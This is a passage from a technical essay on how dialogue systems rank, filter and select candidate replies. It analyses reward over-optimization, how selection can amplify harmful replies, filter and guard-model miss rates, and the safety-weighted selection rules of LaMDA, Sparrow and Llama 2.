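| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 89% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 51% | 100% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | −47% | 91% |

Viola had about seven candidates a turn, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 1.1 nats. MILABOT's pool of thirteen corresponds to 1.6 nats, and the twenty BlenderBot candidates to 2.0. These values are at the low end of the range that Gao and colleagues measured. Quality would start to fall before the pool reached 20 candidates only if $\alpha/\beta$ were below 2.9, which would mean that quality peaked at a very small pool size.

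Three of the reward models tested on short Python problems did best with no selection at all, so such rankers do exist. A narrower fault can also matter early. When Khalaf and colleagues' artificial score was wrong only for the top 5% of replies, a tuned selection method already produced 10% more true reward than plain best-of-n at about 50 candidates. Still, for a socialbot with a reasonable ranker and a dozen candidates, adding candidates probably still raised average quality.

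The KL values are only a rough guide for a socialbot, because the formula assumes independent draws from one model. Beirami and colleagues prove that even for such draws, the formula gives only an upper bound. The bound is accurate when the model is unlikely to write the same reply twice. But a small set of templates behaves much like a generator with only two equally likely replies, for which the true KL divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, even with a million draws.

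For a mixed pool, the KL divergence can exceed the value the formula gives. Suppose thirteen sources each return a different fixed sentence for a given message. A random pick sends each sentence with probability 1/13, while the ranker always sends the same one. The KL divergence is then $\ln 13$, or 2.6 nats, compared with 1.6 from the formula. Two methods with the same KL divergence can also do different amounts of damage. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, which trains the generator against the score, used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve quality and to over-optimize the score. They advise against comparing selection methods by KL divergence.

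### When harmful candidates have more variable scores

A ranker can score harmful candidates lower on average and still rank too many of them first. Suppose harmless candidates have normally distributed scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while harmful ones have a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 2. The ranker puts the harmless candidate first in 67% of pairs with one of each.

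What matters near the top is how common each score is in the two groups. The density of harmful scores divided by that of harmless ones is

$$r(s) = \frac{1}{2}\exp\left(\frac{s^2}{2} - \frac{(s+1)^2}{8}\right).$$

Harmful candidates are half as likely as others to score 1, but about 1.2 times as likely to score 2, 6 times as likely to score 3 and 65 times as likely to score 4. If 0.1% of all candidates are harmful, about 6% of those scoring 4 are harmful, and at a score of 5 harmful candidates outnumber the rest. Scores that high are rare, but they are more likely to appear in a large pool.

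Averaging over the possible winning scores gives these results for independent draws and a pool harm rate of 0.1%:

| $n$ | Harm rate of selected replies | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.065% | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.085% | 0.85 |
| 8 | 0.105% | 1.05 |
| 20 | 0.17% | 1.7 |
| 100 | 0.43% | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.8% | 18 |

A pool of two candidates works best in this example, and selection starts to amplify harm at eight. That is well within the size of a socialbot's pool, though measured average quality may not start to decline until the pool is much larger.

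Yano and colleagues derive a rough formula for when the group with the wider spread catches up. Let $\Delta\mu$ be the lead of harmless (or correct) replies in average score, and $\Delta\sigma$ the amount by which the standard deviation of harmful (or wrong) ones is larger. Then

$$n^{\star} \approx e^{\frac{1}{2}(\Delta\mu/\Delta\sigma)^2}.$$

The formula gives 1.6 for this example, which fits a harm rate that starts rising after two candidates. But the formula leaves out how common each group is, and harmful replies become the majority of winners only at a few hundred thousand candidates. Yano and colleagues found that correcting for group size made little difference to their results on math and programming answers, but the correction matters enormously when one group is a thousandth of the pool.

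We do not know whether real rankers score harmful replies this erratically. This is plausible because a ranker that saw few harmful replies in training has had little chance to correct its errors on them. Yano and colleagues found a wider spread among wrong answers, but this is only weak support because a wrong answer to a math problem is a poor stand-in for a dangerous reply.

### Heavy-tailed errors

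The tails of a normal distribution shrink so quickly that less than 1% of values at least four standard deviations above the mean are also at least five above it. If quality and error are both normal, a very high score therefore most likely comes from a fair amount of each. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a 2023 forum post, contrasts this with heavy-tailed distributions, whose tails shrink more slowly than any exponential. In those distributions, one extreme value is more likely than two moderately large ones, so a very high score usually comes almost entirely from quality or almost entirely from error.

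Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, turn this into theorems. They write the score as $V + X$, where $V$ is true quality and $X$ is an independent error, and model selection as accepting only replies that score at least $t$. If the error is heavy-tailed in a slightly stricter sense and quality has a finite mean and a sufficiently lighter tail, then

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} E[V \mid X+V \ge t] = E[V].$$

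As selection gets stronger without limit, the expected quality of the chosen response can end up no better than that of a random pick. But if the error's tail is lighter than exponential and quality has no upper limit, expected quality grows without bound.

The theorem also applies to harm if $V$ is 1 for a harmless reply and 0 for a harmful one. As the threshold rises, heavy-tailed errors bring the harm rate back to the pool's rate, an amplification factor of 1. With sufficiently light-tailed errors, the harm rate falls to zero. In the comments on the 2023 post, a reader objected that returning to the starting point is not catastrophic. The reply was that the name echoes "catastrophic forgetting", a machine-learning term for losing a learned skill, and that nothing worse can happen while error and quality are independent.

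Selection can do much worse when the size of the errors depends on the quality of the reply. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Errors have a standard deviation of 2 for replies with quality between −1 and 1, and are zero for all others. The scores are unbiased and every error is light-tailed, yet the expected quality of the top-scoring replies tends to 0 as the score cutoff rises. This happens because only ordinary replies get large errors, so they take all the highest scores. Selection would have worked if the errors on excellent replies had been equally large. The unequal-spread example works the same way, with harmful replies getting the larger errors.

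Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) show in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* that if quality and error are jointly normal and quality varies more than error, expected quality rises with the score even if error depends strongly on quality. They also construct a heavy-tailed case in which the largest errors fall on the worst replies. In that case, expected quality above a high threshold $m$ shrinks in proportion to $1/m^{\,b-1}$, where a larger $b$ means a lighter tail. With $b = 3$, doubling the threshold cuts expected quality to a quarter, and expected quality approaches its lowest possible value as the threshold rises. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call such an outcome the strong form of Goodhart's law, in which pursuing a measure damages the goal. In the weak form, further pursuit is merely useless.

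Lighter tails make the collapse faster in Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, so a team can't conclude that its ranker is safe just because extreme errors are rare.

Kwa and colleagues also examined two open reward models. Scores from one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, were approximately normally distributed across 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The distribution of its scores for strings of random tokens was harder to classify, and a directed search for high-scoring strings found only modest scores. The evidence mostly points to light tails. If errors were also independent of quality, light tails would rule out the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the discrepancy arises because error and quality are not independent, though they say the earlier reward models may have had heavier tails.

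Dependence seems the likelier explanation. A Starling-7B model was among the rankers that did worse than a random pick on Python problems, so light tails on general text apparently did little to prevent this. A histogram of all scores can't settle the question for harm either, because at a harm rate of 0.1%, 16,000 replies would include about 16 harmful ones, too few to change its shape even if several scored near the top.

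### How far more comparison data helps

Gao and colleagues found that more training comparisons gave better results, but they found no clean formula for how much better. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL budget, the achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\; K)}.$$

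Their theory treats replies as having normally distributed quality with standard deviation $\sigma$, and assumes that a share $p$ of them could answer a given message. Any selection method then obeys

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The data limit the gain because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ replies, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the message. The comparisons give no information about the rest. Even a perfect choice among those $2pM$ replies can gain only about as much as the largest of $2pM$ normal draws. The KL limit applies however good the data is. At 2.0 nats, it caps the gain at about $2\sigma$. For comparison, a perfect ranker choosing among 20 independent candidates gains $1.87\sigma$.

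To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They scored 8,192 replies to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score that each proxy reached at any $n$. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for $\ln M$ and 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$. The $\ln M$ curve fit slightly better than $\sqrt{\ln M}$ when the labels were noisy, but the advantage of $\sqrt{\ln M}$ was clearer for the larger proxies. The exact curve is less certain than the steeply diminishing returns. Under $\sqrt{\ln M}$, using 500 times as much data raises that term by only 40%.

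The law revises the earlier account by making the right amount of selection depend on the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL budget of about $\ln(pM)$. The KL divergence of best-of-n is close to $\ln n - 1$ for large $n$, so the useful number of candidates grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. The law describes the best achievable result, so quality may still fall when a team selects harder than its data supports.

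By this reasoning, many dialogue systems could use larger pools. With 50,000 comparisons, and one reply in a thousand relevant to a given message, the data limit is 4.6 nats, more than twice what 20 candidates use. But a ranker learns about harm only from comparisons that include harmful replies. If 0.1% of replies were harmful, the largest training set, with 600,000 replies, would include about 600 harmful ones, and the smallest, with 1,200, would include about one. A ranker could therefore have enough data about ordinary quality to justify hundreds of candidates, even though its training data included almost no harmful replies, which most need a low score.

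### What the average leaves out

All these scaling curves plot the average gold score, which can rise even as harmful replies become more common. In the unequal-spread example, going from 20 to 100 candidates raises the harm rate from 0.17% to 0.43%. If the ranker scores harmless replies correctly, the larger pool also raises the average quality of the harmless replies it selects by about 0.64 standard deviations. The overall average would fall only if each harmful reply scored more than 200 standard deviations below a normal winner, so the curve would keep rising under any ordinary scoring scale.

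Averages can hide even common failures. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a case in which the average change was positive although more than a quarter of samples got worse. That study trained models instead of ranking finished replies, but an average over ranked replies can hide failures in the same way.

The gold model may also share the proxy's mistakes. Gao and colleagues point out that their experiment can't capture any mismatch between the gold labels and what people want. If both models gave high scores to confident medical advice, the gold score would rise as dangerous advice became more common.

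Aouad and colleagues' test set contains just over a million replies. If 0.1% were harmful, that would be about a thousand replies, probably enough to show whether harmful replies cluster near the top of a proxy's ranking. But the gold model gives each reply only a single quality score, so someone would first have to identify the harmful ones.

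## Where filters and fixed rules leave gaps

A filter can block a harmful candidate no matter how highly the ranker scores it. But every filter misses some harmful text, and on some turns a fixed rule picks the reply before the ranker compares the candidates.

### Filtering before or after ranking

Suppose a share $p$ of candidates are harmful and the filter passes a share $m$ of those, its miss rate. A random candidate is then both harmful and passed with probability $pm$. If the candidates and the filter's errors are independent, at least one harmful candidate out of $n$ survives with probability

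$$1-(1-pm)^n.$$

With $p = 1\%$ and $m = 10\%$, the chance that at least one harmful candidate survives the filter is 0.1% with one candidate and 2% with twenty. The ranker then selects from the remaining candidates, including any harmful ones the filter missed. If it always ranks harmful candidates above harmless ones, users receive a harmful reply every time one survives.

A system can also rank first, check only the winner and send a template if the winner fails. With the same worst-case ranker, the harm rate is then $m\left[1-(1-p)^n\right]$:

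| $n$ | No filter | Filter, then rank | Rank, then check the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.50% | 0.49% |
| 20 | 18% | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 1,000 | practically 100% | 63% | 10% |

Whether the system filters before or after ranking hardly matters in a pool the size of a socialbot's. In very large pools, checking only the winner keeps the harm rate at or below $m$, because the filter has one chance per turn to make a mistake instead of $n$. This advantage depends on sending the template when the winner fails the check. If the system instead moves down the ranking until a candidate passes, it sends the same reply as if it had filtered first, provided that the ranker scores each candidate separately.

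Filter errors are rarely independent. A filter that reads only the candidate will pass "I agree" after every bigoted remark, so it misses close to 100% of that kind of harm even if it misses only 10% on average. A second filter may not help much, because it may make the same mistakes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reports that a third of the wrong answers to a set of math problems fooled at least six of eight language models acting as judges. Two filters that each miss 10% of harm would together miss 1% if their errors were independent, but would still miss 10% if their errors were the same.

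### Viola's guardrails and Amazon's tools

Viola filtered candidate responses before ranking them. Its original filter for offensive text came with Amazon's toolkit, but Cho and colleagues found that it often flagged harmless remarks, such as "i kicked his butt in Mario Kart" and "justin you". They replaced it with Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier that was more accurate on their internal test set. They don't report how often either filter missed offensive text, so it's unclear whether the change let more or fewer harmful candidates through.

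The team used one toxicity threshold for both users' messages and candidate responses. Viola replied to a user's message that crossed it with a template expressing discomfort, and dropped any candidate that crossed it. If Viola wrongly flags a user's message, it scolds someone who said nothing wrong, but if it wrongly flags a candidate, it usually loses only one of about seven. A threshold lenient enough to avoid false alarms on users' messages was therefore probably more lenient than it needed to be for candidates.

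Another guardrail used an intent classifier to catch claims that only a human could make. BlenderBot's remark that it had always wanted to see Las Vegas is such a claim. Viola sent it, so either the guardrail missed it or the team added the guardrail later.

Amazon built a classifier for the competition, starting from a list of 800 prohibited words. Its scientists ranked more than 5,000 forum conversations by how often these words appeared. They also trained an initial classifier on public comments labeled for offensiveness and used it to pick comments from both ends of the ranking that it classified with high confidence. This gave them 10 million offensive and 10 million inoffensive examples for the final classifier.

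Labeling that many comments by hand would have been impractical. But the method leaves out borderline comments and preserves mistakes the first classifier made with high confidence. If that classifier rated a politely worded racist remark inoffensive with high confidence, the remark could become a training example of harmless text.

Word lists also miss rephrasings. Schallock, Agress and colleagues give the example of requests for stock tips in *ZOTBOT*, their account of a socialbot from the University of California, Irvine. A pattern written to catch "Should I invest in Amazon stocks?" may miss a user who wonders aloud about buying shares in the company. The team therefore wrote sample sentences and flagged messages with a similar meaning. This substantially reduced misses in internal tests, but the team needed several rounds of adjustment to reduce false alarms to an acceptable level. ZOTBOT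 also ran an offensive-speech classifier on the reply it had selected.

Many bad replies contain nothing offensive for a filter to catch. In *Further Advances in Open Domain Dialog Systems in the Third Alexa Prize*, Gabriel, Liu and colleagues report that annotators judged 9.5% of the finalists' replies irrelevant or inappropriate, although Amazon had given every team a sensitive-content detector. That figure includes dull replies as well as harmful ones, so it doesn't measure how often replies were harmful.

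### Training a filter on conversations

The classifiers from Amazon and Detoxify learned mostly from comments that people wrote to each other online. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2021), in *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents*, tested whether such training carries over to chatbots. They asked crowdworkers to provoke chatbots into offensive replies and to label the results, which gave them 5,784 conversations. They then compared classifiers trained with and without this data, using the F1 score, which falls with both missed harm and false alarms:

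| Training data | F1 on Wikipedia comments | F1 on adversarial chatbot conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Older datasets only | 84.8 | 60.7 |
| With the new conversations, without earlier turns | 83.3 | 78.3 |
| With the new conversations, including earlier turns | 83.3 | 80.8 |

A classifier that did well on comments was much worse at classifying conversations with a chatbot. Training on provoked replies produced most of the improvement, and including the earlier turns added only 2.5 points.

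Xu and colleagues then used the best classifier as a filter for BlenderBot. If it flagged either the user's message or the reply, the system proposed a new topic from a list of 1,087 safe ones. In 180 adversarial test conversations, BlenderBot's replies were safe 55% of the time without a filter and 94.4% with it. The remaining ten replies (5.6%) were unsafe, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 10%. Filters using classifiers trained on older data reached at most 83.9% safe replies. The new filter had no clear effect on how engaging people found the chatbot.

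The filtered systems responded safely about 98% of the time on 180 less tricky test cases taken from toxic Wikipedia comments. Both tests used deliberately difficult messages, so neither measures how often the systems respond harmfully in ordinary conversation.

Xu and colleagues also tested one reply at a time, whereas a hybrid system filters a pool of candidates. If each of seven candidates independently had a 5.6% chance of being harmful and passing the filter, at least one would get through on 33% of turns. The real figure would probably be lower, because candidates for the same message tend to fail together and a flag on the user's message blocks all of them.

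### How well current classifiers judge replies

Newer filters are often language models, known as guard models, that read the message and the reply together. Their miss rates vary widely. *ExpGuard* (2026) tested several on five public sets of replies. The original Llama Guard (2023) missed 58.2% of harmful replies on average, while one version of Aegis-Guard (2024) missed 20.7%. That Aegis-Guard version's miss rate ranged from 9.1% to 33.9% depending on the test set, so a developer can't rely on a published average for $m$.

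A filter can miss less harmful content by flagging more content overall. *Exstill* (2026), by the developer of two of the models it compares, reports that Llama Guard 4 flagged the smallest share of harmless content, 6.8%. But Llama Guard 4's F1 score in English was 13 to 15 points below that of the developer's larger model, which flagged 9.8% of harmless content. Three other guard models flagged 17.8% to 29.2%.

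*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports an average F1 of 83.3 for a guard that checks a reply as the model writes it and uses the same decision rule on every test set. Tuning the rule separately for each set would have raised the score by about three points, but in deployment there is no way to tell which test set a user's message resembles.

At least a sixth of the replies in those test sets were unsafe. If only 0.1% of a system's replies are harmful, and a filter misses 10% of those and wrongly blocks 5% of the rest, about 98% of the replies it blocks will be harmless. A team that reviews them may be tempted to loosen the filter.

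Context can also change a guard's judgment when it shouldn't. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) collected 54,179 replies to harmful requests and had five guard models judge each one twice, the second time with five harmless Wikipedia passages added to the user's request. The judgment changed in 8.4% of cases on average. The researchers checked 150 of these changes by hand, and in 64% a correct judgment had become wrong.

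A single retrieved passage was enough to cause most of the changes in the filters' verdicts, and telling the filters to ignore the passages helped only a little. Of the changes, 64% introduced a mistake and 36% corrected one, so the net loss of accuracy was only about two percentage points. But a hybrid system often retrieves text about the user's topic, and if it also shows that text to the filter, a harmful reply that the filter blocks on one turn may pass on another.

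The same words can be acceptable in one situation and harmful in another, so the judgment should sometimes change with the context. *Guarding with Judgment* (2026) tested guards for text and images on pairs of such cases. On one type of context change, its new model scored 41.97% on a measure that combines diagnosing the situation with choosing the right action for both cases in a pair. The two general models used for comparison scored 5.12% and 10.03%, so training clearly helped, but the new model still did poorly.

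Few studies measure how filters perform on a deployed chatbot. *@GrokSet* (2026) ran Detoxify on public replies by Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, and three annotators reviewed all 366 flagged cases. Safety failures made up 0.09% of replies, and some occurred because Grok had copied a hostile user's tone. The annotators reviewed only flagged replies, so this figure excludes any harmful ones that Detoxify missed.

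### Sending a template or drawing again

When a filter blocks a reply, the system can send a safe template or draw new replies until one passes. If it sends the template, a user sees a harmful reply only when the first draw is harmful and the filter misses it, which has probability $pm$.

Drawing again gives the filter more chances to miss something. Let $f$ be the rate of wrongful blocking, the share of harmless replies that the filter blocks. Each draw passes with probability

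$$s = pm + (1-p)(1-f),$$

where the first term covers harmful replies and the second harmless ones. The chance that the first reply to pass comes on draw $k$ and is harmful is $(1-s)^{k-1}pm$. Adding this up over all $k$ gives

$$\frac{pm}{s} = \frac{pm}{pm+(1-p)(1-f)}.$$

With $p = 50\%$, $m = 10\%$ and $f = 5\%$, the harm rate is 5% with a template and $0.05/0.525$, or about 9.5%, with redrawing. Keeping $m$ and $f$ the same and changing only $p$ gives:

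| Pool harm rate | Harm rate with template | Harm rate with redrawing | Share of turns that get the template |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.010% | 0.011% | 5% |
| 10% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 14% |
| 50% | 5.0% | 9.5% | 48% |
| 90% | 9.0% | 49% | 82% |

Redrawing multiplies the harm rate by $1/s$. This factor is close to 1 when harm is rare, because nearly every draw passes. It is larger when harm is common, because the filter blocks most draws and each redraw gives a harmful reply another chance to get through. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the same formula for $f=0$ in a study of math training data and proves that the share of passing samples that are bad rises as the generator gets worse.

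The average pool harm rate can hide this effect. Suppose $p$ is 0.1% on 99% of messages and 90% on the other 1%, perhaps because the users sending them are trying to provoke the system. The average is then about 1%. If harm were spread evenly at that rate, the output harm rate would be 0.100% with a template and 0.106% with redrawing. With harm concentrated in 1% of messages, redrawing raises the output harm rate to 0.50%, five times the rate with a template.

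Repeated blocks therefore suggest that a message is provocative. In this example, a message whose first three draws are all blocked has a 98% chance of being one of the provocative ones. A system could redraw once, which would replace most wrongly blocked replies, and send the template if the second draw is also blocked.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found a similar pattern in computer code. They generated programs with language models until one passed basic tests, then checked it with much more thorough tests. Generating more programs could not reduce the chance that a passing program was wrong, and problems that took more attempts tended to produce more wrong programs that passed. When they penalized wrong programs, the best limit was often five attempts or fewer. For some weak models it was zero, because using no program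 was better. They didn't test dialogue, but a harmful reply can also do far more harm than a good one does good.

If the ranker does not account for harm, filtering a pool of candidates before ranking them has the same effect as redrawing until one passes: the chosen reply is equally likely to be harmful. With seven candidates and $p = 50\%$, at least one nearly always passes, so the harm rate is again about 9.5%.

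### Priority responses

A priority response goes out without any comparison, so the ranker can't correct a rule that fires at the wrong time. If rules decide a share $g$ of turns and their replies are harmful at rate $q$, the overall harm rate is

$$gq + (1-g)P,$$

where $P$ is the harm rate on the ranked turns. With $g = 10\%$, $q = 1\%$ and $P = 0.05\%$, this is 0.145%. A perfect ranker would lower it only to 0.1%.

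Some of MILABOT's rules were very easy to trigger. If the user's message contained a word such as "who" or "what", Serban and colleagues gave priority to any valid answer from Evi, Amazon's question-answering service. If Evi had no answer to the whole message, MILABOT sent Evi parts of the message and gave priority to any valid answer to those. "I don't know what to do anymore" contains "what", so MILABOT could have replied with a definition of some phrase in it. The system would have already generated the other candidates, but it would have discarded a more suitable one without scoring it.

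Viola's team noticed that Evi often treated ordinary remarks as questions and gave strange answers, so the team added a classifier to check that the message was a question before using Evi's reply.

Other rules in MILABOT compared the user's message with 315 trigger phrases. Most matches needed both a similar meaning and a relevant keyword, but some needed only a similar meaning. The rules were partly meant to keep the bot from stating political opinions. If a user asked what it thought of Donald Trump, it could reply, "Sometimes, truth is stranger than fiction." That reply is safe in this context, but a loose match could trigger it after an unrelated message.

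### When only weak candidates are left

Heavy filtering can leave the ranker with little to choose from. At a pool harm rate of 90%, the filter from the redrawing example rejects all seven candidates on 24% of turns and passes exactly one on another 38%, so the ranker has no choice to make on 62% of turns.

Slow generators have a similar effect. Viola dropped replies from two of its neural generators if they took more than a second. The team later doubled the parallel calls to these generators and went ahead once half had finished, so speed partly determined which candidates the ranker saw. With $p = 50\%$, the filter blocks every candidate on only 0.5% of turns when all seven arrive in time, but on 23% when only two do.

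In Cho and colleagues' validation data, 297 turns (38%) had only one candidate. Annotators judged 13% of these lone candidates bad, compared with 49% of candidates that had competitors. Many of the lone candidates were probably templates that Viola used when it classified the user's intent with high confidence. For the 38 that were bad, the ranker had no alternative to choose.

When no candidate is acceptable, the system needs a fallback response, which is hard to choose well. MILABOT had 35 stock phrases, including "I don't know" and "Was that a question?" The team trained a model on 12,000 labeled examples to choose among them, but its scores had a rank correlation of 0.07 with people's ratings, so it did little better than a random pick. Most of these phrases are harmless in small talk, but "Was that a question?" would be a cruel reply to someone who has just mentioned a death in the family.

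ZOTBOT used a neural generator as its fallback instead of apologizing for not knowing how to respond, so users heard text nobody had reviewed when the system had no other response. Schallock and colleagues report that the generator's replies were sometimes inaccurate, offensive or uncomfortable. Conversations that used the generator had lower ratings, though this may be because they were already going badly. The average rating across all conversations hardly changed, from 3.09 before the team added the generator to 3.05 afterwards.

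### Why some replies should skip the ranker

For a few kinds of message, skipping the comparison between candidate responses is safer. The Alexa Prize rules required socialbots to decline requests for medical, legal or financial advice and direct the user to another source, such as a human expert. If a user showed signs of distress, the bot had to give a standard reply written by the Alexa Prize team. Viola had a separate set of templates for these cases.

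People can review a rule's fixed reply in advance, and it doesn't change with the number of candidates the system draws. A ranker trained to keep users talking might rank a sympathetic reply that gives bad advice highest. Suppose 2% of ranked replies to people in distress are harmful. If a rule recognizes 80% of these people's messages and sends a harmless reply to each, the harm rate falls to 0.4%. False alarms matter less here, since referring someone with an ordinary question to an expert is usually only a nuisance.

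A fixed rule's guarantee covers only the messages the rule recognizes. Viola's rules relied on an intent classifier whose result could change with punctuation. Alexa's speech recognition supplied no punctuation, so a separate model had to guess it, and a wrong guess could stop a rule from firing.

People in distress also don't always use obvious words. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) simulated conversations with users in crisis and found that 54.8% of the harmful replies came in the early stages, when the signs of distress were indirect. A rule triggered by a particular phrase would miss many of these. According to *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026), OpenAI has found that its safeguards become less reliable as a conversation goes on, so a system may fail to recognize distress late in a conversation that it would have caught at the start.

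The fixed reply also has to suit the person who receives it. Changing the topic, as Xu and colleagues did, is a reasonable response to an insult but a terrible one to someone who mentions suicide. *HRGuard* (2026), a study of manipulation in relationships, draws half its test conversations from people seeking to manipulate someone and half from victims. It scores refusals separately from protective help, because a refusal that stops a manipulator can leave a victim without help.

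## Selection rules that keep harmful candidates out

Besides adding filters and fixed rules, a team can change how the ranker itself chooses, for example by giving it a safety score, combining several reward models or making its choices less extreme. The best evidence that this can reduce harm comes from an experiment in which people tried to make language models produce harmful responses.

### Picking the least harmful of sixteen replies

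Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, asked 324 crowdworkers to provoke AI assistants into harmful replies, and collected 38,961 attacks. Some of the assistants were language models prompted with examples of good behavior. Others used the same prompted models but generated 16 replies at each turn, ranked them with a harmlessness reward model and kept the two least harmful. With every assistant, the crowdworker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one.

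The generator was the same with and without ranking, so the comparison nearly isolates the effect of selection. Selection made the assistants harder to attack at all three model sizes, from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters. At the largest size, it matched reinforcement learning with the same reward model on the harmlessness score.

That score came from the reward model that did the selecting, so it would have improved even if the model had learned something irrelevant to harm. The crowdworkers' ratings of their own success are better evidence, because they didn't know which assistant they were attacking. These ratings also favored selection, although people often disagreed about what counted as a success. When reviewers rated a sample of the conversations again, their agreement was 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

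Unlike most socialbot rankers, this ranker had the advantage of being trained on many harmful replies of the kind it would have to reject. They came from thousands of attacks on the largest prompted model, in which people had marked the more harmful of two replies to the same message. Pang and colleagues' joy ranker, which halved the rate of controversial replies, was trained only on indirect labels.

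Many harmful replies still got through. Suppose each of a model's replies to an attack has an independent 50% chance of being harmful. Without selection, at least one of the two replies shown is harmful 75% of the time. With a perfect ranker, that happens only when at least 15 of the 16 candidates are harmful, or about once in 3,900 turns. The real ranker must therefore have misjudged some replies, or some attacks must have made nearly every candidate harmful. In the second case, a ranker can help only if the system also has a fallback response.

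### A threshold compared with a weighted sum

A system that ranks only on harmlessness ignores whether a reply is any good, so most systems need to combine safety with quality. Suppose a user who has taken a strong painkiller asks about having some wine, and the system has two candidates:

| Candidate | Engagement | Safety | 0.7 × engagement + 0.3 × safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Go on, you've earned it!" | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.72 |
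| "That can be dangerous. Please ask a pharmacist first." | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.64 |

The weighted sum picks the dangerous reply because its lead in engagement outweighs its poor safety score. A rule that first rejects every candidate with a safety score below 0.8 picks the warning, however engaging the other reply is. The team could also make the weighted sum pick the warning here by lowering the weight on engagement below 0.62, but a more engaging reply with the same safety score as the dangerous one could still win.

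Google's dialogue model LaMDA used a threshold. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, describe a system that drops candidates whose predicted safety is too low and ranks the rest by

$$3P(\text{sensible}) + P(\text{specific}) + P(\text{interesting}).$$

The same network writes the replies and predicts these ratings. It learned to predict safety ratings from crowdworkers' labels on 48,000 turns of conversation, some of which were deliberate attempts to provoke it.

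On 1,458 provocative test turns, the largest version without any of this training gave safe replies 88% of the time. Training for quality and safety, together with the new selection rule, raised this to 94.6%. Further training to look up facts raised it to 95.2%, a difference small enough to be chance. The share of sensible replies on a separate test also rose, from 80.2% to 92.8%.

This result can't be credited to selection alone, because Thoppilan and colleagues also retrained the generator on 800,000 turns that the model had rated safe and good, which probably improved the candidates themselves. Without safety training, increasing the model from 2 billion to 137 billion parameters raised the share of safe responses only from 84.8% to 88%.

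Unlike the weighted sum, a threshold ignores a candidate's safety score once the candidate passes, so a reply that barely passes can beat a much safer one by being slightly more interesting. LaMDA's raters could call a reply interesting if it was unexpected or likely to catch someone's attention, which is true of many provocative remarks. If the safety score misses one of these, the quality ranking may favor it. A team can reduce this risk by keeping safety as a term in the ranking after applying the threshold.

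The threshold also has to be much stricter than may seem necessary. Even if safety scores are accurate probabilities, a cutoff of 0.8 admits candidates with up to a 20% chance of being harmful.

### How Sparrow averages its rules

DeepMind's dialogue agent Sparrow multiplied its scores instead. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, wrote 23 rules, such as not making threats and not offering financial advice, and trained one model to estimate the probability that the agent had followed each. A second reward model predicted which reply people would prefer. Sparrow wrote four replies from the conversation alone and four using web search results, and sent the one with the highest value of

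$$R = \frac{e^{r}}{e^{r}+e^{\bar r}}\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} q_i\right)^{1/n}.$$

Here $r$ is the candidate's preference score, $\bar r$ is the average preference score, and $q_i$ is the probability that the agent has followed rule $i$. The first factor is 0.5 for a candidate with an average score and approaches 1 for one with a very high score.

The $n$th root greatly weakens the penalty for breaking a single rule, although a probability of exactly zero still makes the whole score zero. If a candidate has only a 1% chance of complying with one of the 23 rules and is certain to comply with the others, the second factor is $0.01^{1/23}$, or 0.82, so the candidate loses only 18% of its score. It would beat an average reply that follows every rule if people preferred it to that reply just 61% of the time.

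Without the root, small doubts would accumulate, so a harmless reply with a 95% chance of complying with each of the 23 rules would have a product of only 0.31. Using the lowest $q_i$ instead of the average would count one likely violation in full without accumulating small doubts.

When people tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule, it did so in 8% of conversations, less often than the versions without reinforcement learning. But this version combined reinforcement learning with selection, so the 8% doesn't measure the effect of the formula alone. Training on preferences alone made violations more common, which suggests that people often preferred replies that broke the rules. Glaese and colleagues note that many of the people who gave preferences had never worked with the rules.

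Their methods didn't reduce violations of the rules on stereotypes, medical advice, legal advice, microaggressions and insults. They suspect they collected too little data on these rules, and that web searches often found convincing support for medical claims and even for stereotypes. A reply backed by a web page can earn a high preference score even when it gives advice the agent should have declined to give.

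### Switching to a safety score

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Each was better than the other at predicting human judgments of its own kind, which supports keeping the two separate. The training reward switched between their scores:

$$R_c = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt is tagged as risky or } R_s < 0.15,\\ R_h & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

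On a risky prompt, only the safety score $R_s$ counts, so helpfulness can't offset a dangerous answer's risk. On other prompts, the helpfulness score $R_h$ counts unless the reply itself looks unsafe.

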